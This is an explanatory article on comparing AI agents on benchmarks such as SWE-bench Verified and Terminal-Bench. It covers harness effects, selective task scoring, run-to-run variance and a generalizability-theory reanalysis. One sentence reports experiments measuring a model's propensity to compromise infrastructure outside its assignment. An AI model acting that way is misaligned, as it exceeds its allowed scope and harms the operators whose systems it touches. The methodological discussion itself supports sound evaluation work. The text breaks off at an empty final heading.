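# How to compare AI agents on benchmarks: the effects of the harness, of selecting on outcomes, and of single runs

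## What an agent benchmark score measures

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI system does work that takes many steps. The system works on a computer, where it can run commands, read and edit files, and retry after reading error messages. When it stops, a program checks whether the task was solved. The score is the share of tasks solved, and it appears on leaderboards, in research papers and in announcements of new models.

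An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. Software called the harness (many sources say "scaffold") writes the prompt, lists the tools the model may use, carries out the commands in its replies, handles errors and ends the session. An evaluation of an agent always tests the harness and the model together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The guide also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out tasks and grades the results, but "harness" alone usually means the software around the model.

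### Two common benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, most of them bug reports. A system solves a task by changing the project's code so that a set of tests passes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the parent collection of 2,294 tasks from roughly 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it came with a test that failed before the change and passed after it. Some of the resulting tasks were unfair, because the report was too vague or the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 of the tasks, and its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the screening removed 68.3% of them. The Verified set comes from the remainder. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench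 Verified evaluate?*, give the annotators' estimates that 39% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses 484 of the 500 tasks in its own evaluations, but much of the research on how scores vary still relies on the benchmark.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Each comes with a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment for the work), a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark has its own harness, Terminus 2, but evaluators can use another. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) started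 from an unmodified Terminus 2 with GPT-5.5. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) instead ran a Qwen model on version 2.1 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with five hours for each attempt.

### One task, from issue to verdict

One SWE-bench Verified task concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report has a title ("kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment"), a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, and the error message. OpenAI published the task as an example of a well-made one. The attempt described here is invented, but its harness features are real.

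The harness begins by building the first prompt. The benchmark supplies the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, while the harness's developers write the instructions on how to proceed and choose the tools. In the "bash-only" setup on the official SWE-bench site, the model gets only a command line. Brand and Denain describe another harness, SWE-agent, which adds a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and a search tool.

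The model's reply is only text, such as a request to search the project for `kernS`, and the harness has to find the command in it. mini-SWE-agent, the harness behind the bash-only results, originally extracted commands from the reply's plain text. Version 2 uses tool calling, a structured format for such requests, and SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

Harnesses differ in how they handle a garbled reply from the model. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a developer's reading of the code, reports that mini-swe-agent adds the error message to the conversation and continues the loop, so the model can try again. In Brand and Denain's tests, some models often could not call the available tools, and the attempt failed. A zero on the `kernS` task might therefore mean that the model cannot fix the bug, or only that it formatted its request incorrectly.

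The search request in this attempt is valid, so the harness runs it and returns the output, which points to the file `sympify.py`. The model then sends a request to read the function, and the harness returns the function's text. The harness also sets how long a command may run (60 seconds by default in EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit) and which commands it refuses. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, when a request is refused in the loop that drives Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else.

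The model retains nothing between steps. The harness sends it a new input each time, and anything left out of that input is unavailable to the model. This is central to the argument of *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which treats the harness as the controller of the whole process and the model as one component inside it. The simplest policy, used by mini-SWE-agent, is to append every step to the history and send all of it. OpenHands, another harness, compresses the history with "condensers". The `kernS` bug is small enough that either policy would probably work. In an attempt of several hundred steps, compression can make room for further work, but it can also drop the one error message that explained what went wrong.

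Suppose the model now finds that the variable `kern` is assigned a value on only one path through the function. It edits the file and reruns the example from the issue, which no longer crashes. In Claude Code's loop, the attempt ends when the model sends a reply with no tool call, while in mini-SWE-agent it ends when the harness finds a completion marker.

A harness can also cut an attempt short by limiting its turns or steps. In Anthropic's example, a four-turn session repairs a login module, and a limit of two turns would have stopped it before the edit. Benchmark limits are higher and vary widely. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps in an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the examples in AISBench's *SWEbench User Guide* allow 200, and EvalScope allows 250 by default. An attempt that needs 80 steps fails under the limit of 50 but may succeed under the others. Some harnesses also generate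 several solutions and select one to submit. Brand and Denain note that this can raise performance at a higher cost.

The evaluation software then runs two sets of tests on the changed code, neither of which the model received. One set contains the test from the original fix, which requires that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equal `2*x/(x-1)`. The other contains tests that passed before the change and must still pass, to check that the edit didn't break something else in SymPy. If any test in either set fails, the task counts as unsolved. The model's claim of success and the tidiness of its code don't affect the result.

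### Terms

Anthropic calls one try at a task a "trial". Other sources call it a "run", which can also mean a pass over the whole benchmark. The definitions here distinguish a single try from a full pass.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained language model alone | GPT-5.5, whatever software surrounds it |
| Harness | The software between model and task that builds the prompt, offers tools, handles errors and decides when to stop | mini-SWE-agent |
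| System | One model running in one harness | GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 |
| Task | One problem in a benchmark, scored as solved or not solved | The `kernS` bug |
| Attempt | One try at one task | One session on the `kernS` bug, up to the verdict of the tests |
| Run | One pass of a system over the tasks | 500 attempts, one for each task in SWE-bench Verified |
| Pass rate (pass@1) | The expected share of tasks solved at the first attempt | 310 solved tasks out of 500 in one run give an estimate of 62% |
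| Elicitation | The work of getting a model to show what it can do, through tools, prompts, settings and budgets | Raising a step limit that cut off promising attempts |
| Outcome conditioning | Computing a comparison only on tasks or attempts chosen by how they turned out | Comparing the cost of two systems only on the tasks that both solved |

The pass rate is an expectation, and a run gives only an estimate of it. Suppose that a system would solve task *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* on any given attempt. Its pass rate over *N* tasks is the average of those probabilities:

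pass rate = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

A run records a one or a zero for each task, and the share of ones is an estimate of the pass rate, the agent's average probability of solving a task. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, which the agent solves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The pass rate is 70%, but a single run can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. If the attempts are independent, these scores have probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the score varies much less between runs, but it still varies. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers nevertheless try each task once and report the fraction solved as pass@1.

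### 62% against 65%

In a hypothetical comparison, system A scores 62% on SWE-bench Verified and system B scores 65%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so A solved 310 and B solved 325. Does solving 15 more tasks mean that B is the better system?

People act on gaps of this size. Papers report shifts of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances, according to Zhang and colleagues, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that a reported 3% improvement might justify adopting a new model or investing in a line of research. Benchmark scores also inform safety decisions. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also observed that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of the benchmark ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness, so a model tested with a weak harness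 could score well below a threshold that it would cross with a better one. Measures of harmful behaviour are similarly sensitive. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a model's measured propensity to compromise infrastructure outside its assignment could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, relative to the research setup.

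Before anyone calls B better, they need to know what software surrounded each model, known as its harness. A may have had only a command line and 50 steps, while B ran in its developer's own product with a search tool and no step limit. The two scores could still fairly show which product fixes more bugs, but they would be poor evidence about the models. A's model might well score higher if both ran in the same harness.

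The set of tasks used to calculate each percentage matters just as much. Epoch AI reports in a newsletter post on the difficulties of benchmarking that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Suppose that B's evaluators also could not run 23 tasks, and that B solved 310 of the remaining 477. B would then score 65.0% with the same number of solved tasks as A.

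Whether the 65% is misleading depends on why the 23 tasks are missing. If the reason had nothing to do with their difficulty, B would probably have solved about 15 of them, for a total of 325 out of 500, which is still 65%. But if the evaluators dropped tasks because B ran out of time on them, those tasks should count as failures. B's score on the full set is then 62%, and it leads A only because the evaluators selected tasks by outcome. The published percentage is the same in both cases, so a reader also needs the number of tasks scored and the rule for leaving any out.

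Even with the same harness and the same 500 tasks, A's evaluators would probably get a somewhat different score if they repeated their run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their systems ten times and found that single-run scores for one system could differ by several points. In their example, a rise from 31% to 33% could come from a lucky run of an unchanged system. A rise from 62% to 65%, based on one run each, could also be due to chance. It would help to know how many runs each score is based on, how much the scores varied between runs, and which tasks each system solved.

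More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. If B had the richer harness, a hundred runs of each system would measure the gap precisely, but it would still be unclear how much of it came from the model. The extra runs also wouldn't restore the 23 missing tasks.

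## Decide whether models or complete systems are being compared

If system B scored its 65% in a richer harness than system A's, the two scores may still fairly compare the products, but not the models. Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same score as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a property of the deployed agent. They argue that only the last of these readings is well defined under current reporting.

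An evaluator therefore has to decide first whether the claim is about models or complete systems. That choice determines which harnesses to run and whether a difference between harnesses is part of the result or a source of error.

### Three claims and the designs they need

The simplest claim is that one system beats another. Buyers and others who will use the model and harness together need this claim. The evaluator should run each system as people will use it, usually in the native harness, which the model's developer supplies or recommends. A company with its own harness should test the candidate models in that harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the unit of evaluation for coding agents should be the pair of model and harness. Both systems still need the same tasks and the same way of judging success, because a different judge can change the ranking. *What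 Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that on AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under expert labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge.

A stronger claim is that one model beats another across harnesses. Researchers comparing training methods need this claim, as do developers who plan to build a harness around a model but haven't yet designed it. One option is a locked harness, where every model runs in the same specified harness. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid design, but the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. The alternative is a crossed design, where every model runs in every harness, with at least two of each.

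In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, the top-scoring model depended on the harness. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. GPT-5.4 came first in the most basic harness with 55.0%, Kimi K2.6 in an improved one with 59.0%, and GLM-5.1 in the fullest one with 65.5%. An evaluator who had locked one harness would have reported only one of these winners. Some of the leads were tiny, though. In the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

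A crossed design, which runs every harness with every model, takes many runs, and the evaluator has to decide what to hold fixed. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) crossed four harnesses with four models. They matched the tool permissions, budgets and termination conditions, but kept each harness's own prompts, context management and error recovery. The study took 52,168 attempts, including those for two more native systems and some stress tests. The ranking of the harnesses varied with both the model and the benchmark.

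A safety team may instead want to know whether a model can reach a given level, such as solving half the tasks in a test of hacking skills. The relevant score is then the model's best in any reasonable harness. Reaching the level in one harness is enough to show that the model can do it. Because a low score in a locked harness doesn't show that the model can't, the evaluator should try several harnesses, including the native one, and work to elicit the model's best performance.

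### How generalizability theory separates models from harnesses

Even a crossed design covers only a few harnesses, and the ranking might change with another harness. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, offers a way to estimate how likely that is. Suppose several examiners grade students' essays on several topics. The marks differ because some students write better, but also because a topic suited one student or an examiner liked another's style. Researchers can use the theory to estimate the size of each source of variation and predict how stable the students' ranking would be with more topics or more examiners.

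Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this to agents, with models in place of students, tasks in place of topics and harnesses in place of examiners. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, their formula is:

reliability = var(*M*) / [var(*M*) + var(*IM*)/*n<sub>i</sub>* + var(*MA*)/*n<sub>a</sub>* + residual/(*n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>a</sub>*)]

The result lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means new tasks and harnesses of the same kind would give nearly the same ranking, and a value near 0 means the ranking mostly reflects the particular tasks and harnesses in the evaluation. The variances are calculated on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance of success has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has about 1 and an 88% chance has about 2.

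- var(*M*) is the variance between models that remains after averaging over tasks and harnesses. This is the signal, the thing a ranking of models should pick up.
- var(*IM*) measures how far models have their own strong and weak tasks. One model may be unusually good at database bugs, for example, and a benchmark that happens to contain many of them will flatter it. Dividing by *n<sub>i</sub>*, the number of tasks, reflects that such advantages average out as the tasks become more numerous.
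- var(*MA*) measures how far particular models suit particular harnesses. It shrinks only with *n<sub>a</sub>*, the number of harnesses.
- The residual covers everything specific to one attempt, including chance. The statistical model fixes it at π²/3, or about 3.29, and it shrinks with both numbers.

The formula has no term for a harness that is better than another for every model. Suppose clearer error messages raise every model's log-odds of solving a task by 1. A model that had a 50% chance now has 73%, and one that had 73% now has 88%, so their order stays the same. Leaving out this term works only if all the models run in the same harnesses. If only B's model gets the clearer messages, the gap between A and B includes the full effect of those messages.

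In an invented example, let var(*M*) be 1, var(*IM*) 1, var(*MA*) 0.5 and the residual 3.29. With 50 tasks and one harness, the denominator is 1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.07, and the reliability is 0.63. Other designs give these values:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 17 | 3 | 51 | 0.78 |
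| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.83 |

Almost all the error comes from the 0.5 for the fit between model and harness, which adding tasks does not reduce. Running seventeen tasks in three harnesses therefore ranks the models more reliably than running any number of tasks in one harness.

In a ranking of complete systems, the evaluator also wants to measure the quality of the harness and its match with the model, so the variances from both now count as signal. Suppose that harnesses differ in overall quality with a variance of 0.5, and in which tasks they suit with a variance of 1. The signal is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The error is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50, or about 0.11, so 50 tasks are enough for a reliability of 0.95.

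### What the reanalysis of 22 benchmarks found

Most of Hardy and colleagues' data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for running many models, harnesses and benchmarks on common infrastructure. Its nine benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). The reanalysis used 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses, counting a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The other 13 benchmarks come from Harbor-Index, a small collection of hard tasks, and are used only in an analysis that pools several benchmarks.

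The table gives their estimates for the nine leaderboard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
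| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Every benchmark ranks complete systems with a reliability of at least 0.935, but the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest value is for Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by about 0.10 on τ-bench Airline, where the gain would be largest, and by much less on most of the other benchmarks.

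Hardy and colleagues also estimate how similarly the same models would rank on the same tasks under two different harnesses. Estimated agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Harnesses also affected which tasks a system solved. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models do in which tasks they suit, although neither clearly had the larger effect overall.

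The model rankings in the table appear to be calculated for a single harness, although Hardy and colleagues write of "the observed scaffold coverage". For SWE-bench Verified Mini, they attribute an average of 14.2% of the variance to models, 13.0% to the fit between model and harness, 5.9% to the fit between model and task, and 10.6% to the residual. With these shares, the formula gives a reliability of 0.52 for 50 tasks and one harness, close to the published 0.543. Reliability rises to 0.68 with two harnesses. If the estimates are right, adding a second harness would improve this ranking far more than adding unlimited tasks, which would raise reliability by only 0.01.

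Pooling benchmarks helps for a similar reason. Some models are better at web navigation than at science, and such differences affect an average over nine benchmarks less than a score on one. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. But pooling doesn't average out how well a model generally works with one harness. Their average estimates imply that reliability with a single harness can't exceed about 0.82, however many benchmarks are used.

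Pooling also changes the claim, because the 0.75 applies to a ranking across diverse kinds of work. Such a ranking is of little use to a company that only wants bugs fixed. Hardy and colleagues compared their pooled model ranking with four benchmarks outside the analysis. Agreement averaged 0.79 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.46 for a ranking based on a simple average of scores. However, each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and every interval for the improvement included zero.

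Claims that a model has reached a given score are less reliable than rankings. If a harness adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but several models may cross a 60% threshold. An unusually easy set of tasks has the same effect. Hardy and colleagues therefore count both effects as error when they estimate the reliability of absolute scores. For several benchmarks, this estimate stays near zero even with more tasks, and they conclude that the leaderboard's data can't support reliable absolute scores. However, their calculation concerns a model's average score across harnesses, while a safety team usually cares about the best score the model can achieve.

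### How far to trust these estimates

The central result, that rankings of models are less reliable than rankings of systems, follows partly from the definitions, since the system calculation counts differences between harnesses as signal. The exact values are much less certain. Six of the nine benchmarks had two harnesses and the other three had three, which is very little evidence about how harnesses vary in general. On some benchmarks, few models ran in both harnesses. USACO has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and harness, so only one model ran in both. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and 26 combinations, so only two did.

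The intervals are correspondingly wide. For agreement between harnesses on Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, which includes both almost no agreement and a moderate amount. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard, from 0.631 to 0.947, is narrow enough to show that its harnesses agree fairly well. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks, and its estimate of 0.251 also had a wide interval, from 0.000 to 0.879.

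Few combinations of model, harness and task had more than one attempt, so Hardy and colleagues can't tell how much of the residual is chance and how much comes from a particular model failing a particular task in a particular harness. The ranking formula treats both as error, so being unable to separate them affects it little. But the analysis doesn't show how much a system's score would change if someone repeated the run.

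The choice of harnesses may matter more. Each benchmark on the leaderboard pairs a general-purpose harness with specialist ones, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark. Mature products may differ less from one another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three production coding harnesses across seven models and found that none was consistently best. Where the data could set an upper limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points, although a few pairings of model and harness showed larger gaps in either direction. With such products, the harness could change the ranking less than it did on the leaderboard.

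Reliability also depends on how much the compared models differ. If the models in the invented example differed less, with a var(*M*) of 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability with 50 tasks and three harnesses would fall from 0.83 to 0.55. The same benchmark might therefore separate strong models from weak ones but not reliably rank the current leaders.

### The dispute over locked and native harnesses

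The argument for a locked harness is that it removes an obvious unfairness with little downside. Every model gets the same tools and instructions, so nobody can win by writing a better search tool. Some evidence suggests that one harness can be enough. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) used results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to estimate each model's ability separately from that of its harness. These estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with estimates based only on results from the Terminus 2 harness. But the average model had run in only about three harnesses, including Terminus 2, so the two sets of estimates shared much of their data. The paper suggests that the small number of harnesses may explain the high correlation.

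The objection to locking the harness is that the same harness does not suit every model equally well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harness that makes the model check its own work, which should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. A developer may also have trained its model on a particular set of tools, and a locked harness with different tools would then understate how well the model performs for its users. Both effects are part of the var(*MA*) term, which locking the harness hides but does not reduce.

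Native harnesses avoid this handicap because each developer can choose the tools and prompts that suit its model. But the score then includes the developer's engineering, so a company with a large product team may appear to have the better model.

A developer's own harness may help its model less than people expect. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private coding tasks, each in its developer's harness and in a neutral one. In its developer's harness, Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower (95% interval -10.0 to +7.5) and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher (-4.4 to +6.9). The experiment therefore found no clear advantage for the developer's harness, but it couldn't rule out one of several points.

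Native harnesses are the better choice for comparing systems, because the harness is part of the product. Running every model in the same locked harness is a reasonable start for comparing models, but results from one harness are weak support for a claim about all harnesses. A practical compromise is to run each model in both a shared harness and its own. *Harbor-Index* did this to select difficult tasks, running three model families in their native command-line tools and in Terminus 2.

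Suppose the evaluators of A and B also test each model in both its native harness and a shared one. If B's model leads in both, the claim that it is the better model is more credible. If it leads only in its native harness, the lead could come from B's engineering, or the shared harness could suit B's model badly. Running A's model in B's harness, where the software allows it, would help distinguish these explanations. If A's model gains as much from moving to B's harness as B's model did, the engineering is the more likely explanation.

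## Choose the harness and measure its effect

Running A's model in B's harness might barely change its score or might double it. Researchers have seen both outcomes when they kept the model and changed the harness. The effect depends on how the two harnesses differ and how much those differences matter for the model and the tasks.

### How a harness changes a score

Some tasks take longer or become impossible without a useful tool. Each tool has a schema, which specifies its name and the information a call must contain. An unfamiliar schema makes invalid calls more likely, and even strong models send them. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to search transcripts from their leaderboard. On two of the three benchmarks they examined, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every attempt.

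Results on coding tasks also depend on the edit format. Some harnesses make the model rewrite the whole file, which is slow for long files, and the model may accidentally drop lines. Others require a passage of the old code and its replacement, and reject the edit if the passage doesn't match the file exactly. On the `kernS` task, one wrong space in that passage could block a correct fix. With a syntax check like the one in SWE-agent's editor, the model gets an error immediately if an edit breaks the file's syntax.

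Compressing the history makes room for a longer attempt, but the summary may omit a requirement from the instructions, or the fact that an approach failed, so that the model tries it again. Harnesses also differ in what they show the model at the start. According to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the open-source harness Goose loads a listing of the project's files before the first step, while OpenCode loads nothing automatically.

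When a reply contains an error, the harness can retry, explain the problem or give up. The four harnesses in Zhang and colleagues' *When Agents Fail* handle errors differently. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, retries after a malformed tool call. Pi CLI restarts only after one type of error, OpenCode has no separate fallback, and DeepAgents runs a final pass before it finishes.

Error messages help only if the model changes its behaviour in response. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-4o had to collect records page by page and often asked for page 0, one below the first valid page. It solved the task in all 14 attempts in which it tried another number and in none of the other 16. A harness that corrected the number, or a message that named the first valid page, would probably have made many of those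 16 attempts succeed. Kapoor and Stroebl also found, on a larger scale, that agents that recovered from an error during an attempt were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Part of that difference may be because recovery is easier on easy tasks.

Some harnesses prompt the model to check its work before submitting, which can prevent it from handing in a fix it never ran. In Kapoor and Stroebl's transcripts, agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, although this too is only a correlation. A check can also give false confidence. OpenHands-SDK has explicit verification steps, yet *The Scaffold Effect* classifies 14 of the harness's 100 attempts as verification failures, in which the agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution. The two harnesses without such steps had no failures of this kind.

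The harnesses in the same study also had different stopping rules. Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit, only a 15-minute time limit. With the model MiniMax M2.5, Goose hit its turn limit in 8 of 50 attempts, and OpenCode ran out of time in 10.

A harness's instructions may also contradict the benchmark's. AssistantBench's instructions call for a blank answer if an agent can't find the information, but those of one harness on Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard called for an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models then submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores.

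### Large gaps for the same model

Epoch AI reports that switching only the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These are maximum differences, so a typical switch would change the scores less.

The gap is much larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a random subset of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* solved 34 (68%) in SWE-agent and 17 (34%) in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. In Kapoor and Stroebl's paper, which covers earlier models, SWE-agent also beat the general-purpose harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on this subset.

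The general-purpose harness uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark and has no special interface for viewing and editing code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues explain in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* that the model takes every action by writing Python. To change one line of SymPy, it has to write a program that changes the line.

Each of the two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from a single run, and scores on 50 tasks are noisy. On the leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, two runs of the same system with Claude Opus 4.1 differ by 14 points. Chance could therefore explain part of the 34-point gap, but probably not all of it.

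The same page lists o3 at 46% in one harness and 0% in the other. When a model that can solve almost half the tasks solves none, the evaluator should look for a fault before drawing a conclusion about the model. Kapoor and Stroebl report, for example, that several harnesses stopped working when OpenAI removed an option they used from the interface for o3 and o4-mini. The researchers repaired the harnesses, but an evaluator who had missed the change could have counted the crashes as the models' failures.

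A general-purpose harness can outperform a specialised one. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% in a general-purpose harness and 30.9% in one built for research.

### Four harnesses on six benchmarks

Leaderboard results accumulate over time, and many models never run in every harness. *When Agents Fail* avoids this problem with a crossed design. Its main comparison runs three models in each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, which makes 72 configurations. Each configuration attempts every task four times, for a total of 35,472 attempts. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, can't process images and ran on only four of the benchmarks.

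The table gives each model's lowest and highest average score across the four harnesses on those four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (45 tasks) | 31.1–36.1 | 30.6–62.8 | 10.6–48.9 | 15.0–26.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 37.6–45.8 | 21.6–39.6 | 30.6–43.8 | 26.1–28.7 |
| VitaBench (customer services) | 38.0–49.1 | 45.1–51.0 | 40.3–44.4 | 22.9–31.2 |
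| LOCA-Bench (long planning tasks) | 20.7–50.7 | 12.7–87.0 | 8.3–54.0 | 8.7–36.3 |

The gaps range from less than 3 points, for Qwen on Terminal-Bench 2, to 74 points, for MiniMax on LOCA-Bench.

To find out where attempts go wrong, the researchers check separately whether an attempt ended normally and left something the scorer could evaluate, which they call a valid completion, and whether the result was correct. A pass rate combines the two. If many attempts crash or time out, they suggest examining the interface, the time limits and error recovery. If attempts end normally but leave no valid submission, the likely problem is in the stopping and submission steps. If attempts leave valid submissions with wrong answers, the evaluator should read the transcripts for poor planning or missing support for the task.

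The researchers also calculate how far each pairing of model and harness departs from what the averages predict:

residual = pairing's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Here "rate" means the share of valid completions. If a model averages 5 points above the overall rate and a harness averages 3 points above it, we would expect their pairing to be 8 points above. The residual is the difference between the pairing's actual rate and this expected rate. Kimi in Codex CLI had a residual of -17.6 points on the SWE-bench tasks and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench. Its average residual over all six benchmarks was +0.1, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that Kimi performed about as expected in Codex CLI.

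Valid completion and success can diverge widely. The clearest case is Kimi on ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days:

| Harness | Valid completions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |
| Codex CLI | 100.0% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99.3% | 11.9 |

In Codex CLI and Pi CLI, nearly every attempt ended cleanly with most of the work undone. The researchers suspected that Kimi sometimes planned an action in its reasoning but then sent no tool call or text. They found this in 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI, and none in the other two harnesses. But within each harness, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so this fault explains little of the gap of almost 60 points.

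The method can show at what stage attempts fail, but it can't prove which part of a harness is responsible, because each harness combines prompts, tools and recovery rules, and the experiment swapped whole harnesses. To identify a cause, an evaluator would have to change one feature of a harness and keep everything else the same.

### When the harness does the work

A capable harness can also make different models look equal. *The Double Measurement Confound* examines ComtradeBench, in which agents must fetch every page of trade records from an unreliable data service, retry after faults, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records. The benchmark's standard harness did all of this itself. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8.

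Zhang and colleagues then built a version that left these steps to the model. They compared the two versions on a task with duplicate records, with five attempts per model. They also replaced the benchmark's scorer, which had given invented records the same score, 0.987, as correct ones. The new score ranged from 0, for no correct records, to 1, for exactly the right set.

In the standard harness, seven models submitted identical data and all scored 1. When they had to do the work themselves, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. An evaluator using only the standard harness would have concluded that all seven were equally good at the task.

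A weak model could score zero and still be able to do part of the task. In an intermediate version, where the harness handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records. When it also had to write out the cleaned records itself, it submitted none that were correct. Whether that should count against it depends on the purpose of the test. Zhang and colleagues' rule is that the model must make the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure. If the harness makes them, the evaluator should either have the model make them instead or report the score as a result for the whole system.

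The experiment covers one artificial kind of data work. Zhang and colleagues also ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Changing the harness changed one model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks run for each combination of model and harness. None of the differences was statistically significant.

### Small gaps for the same model

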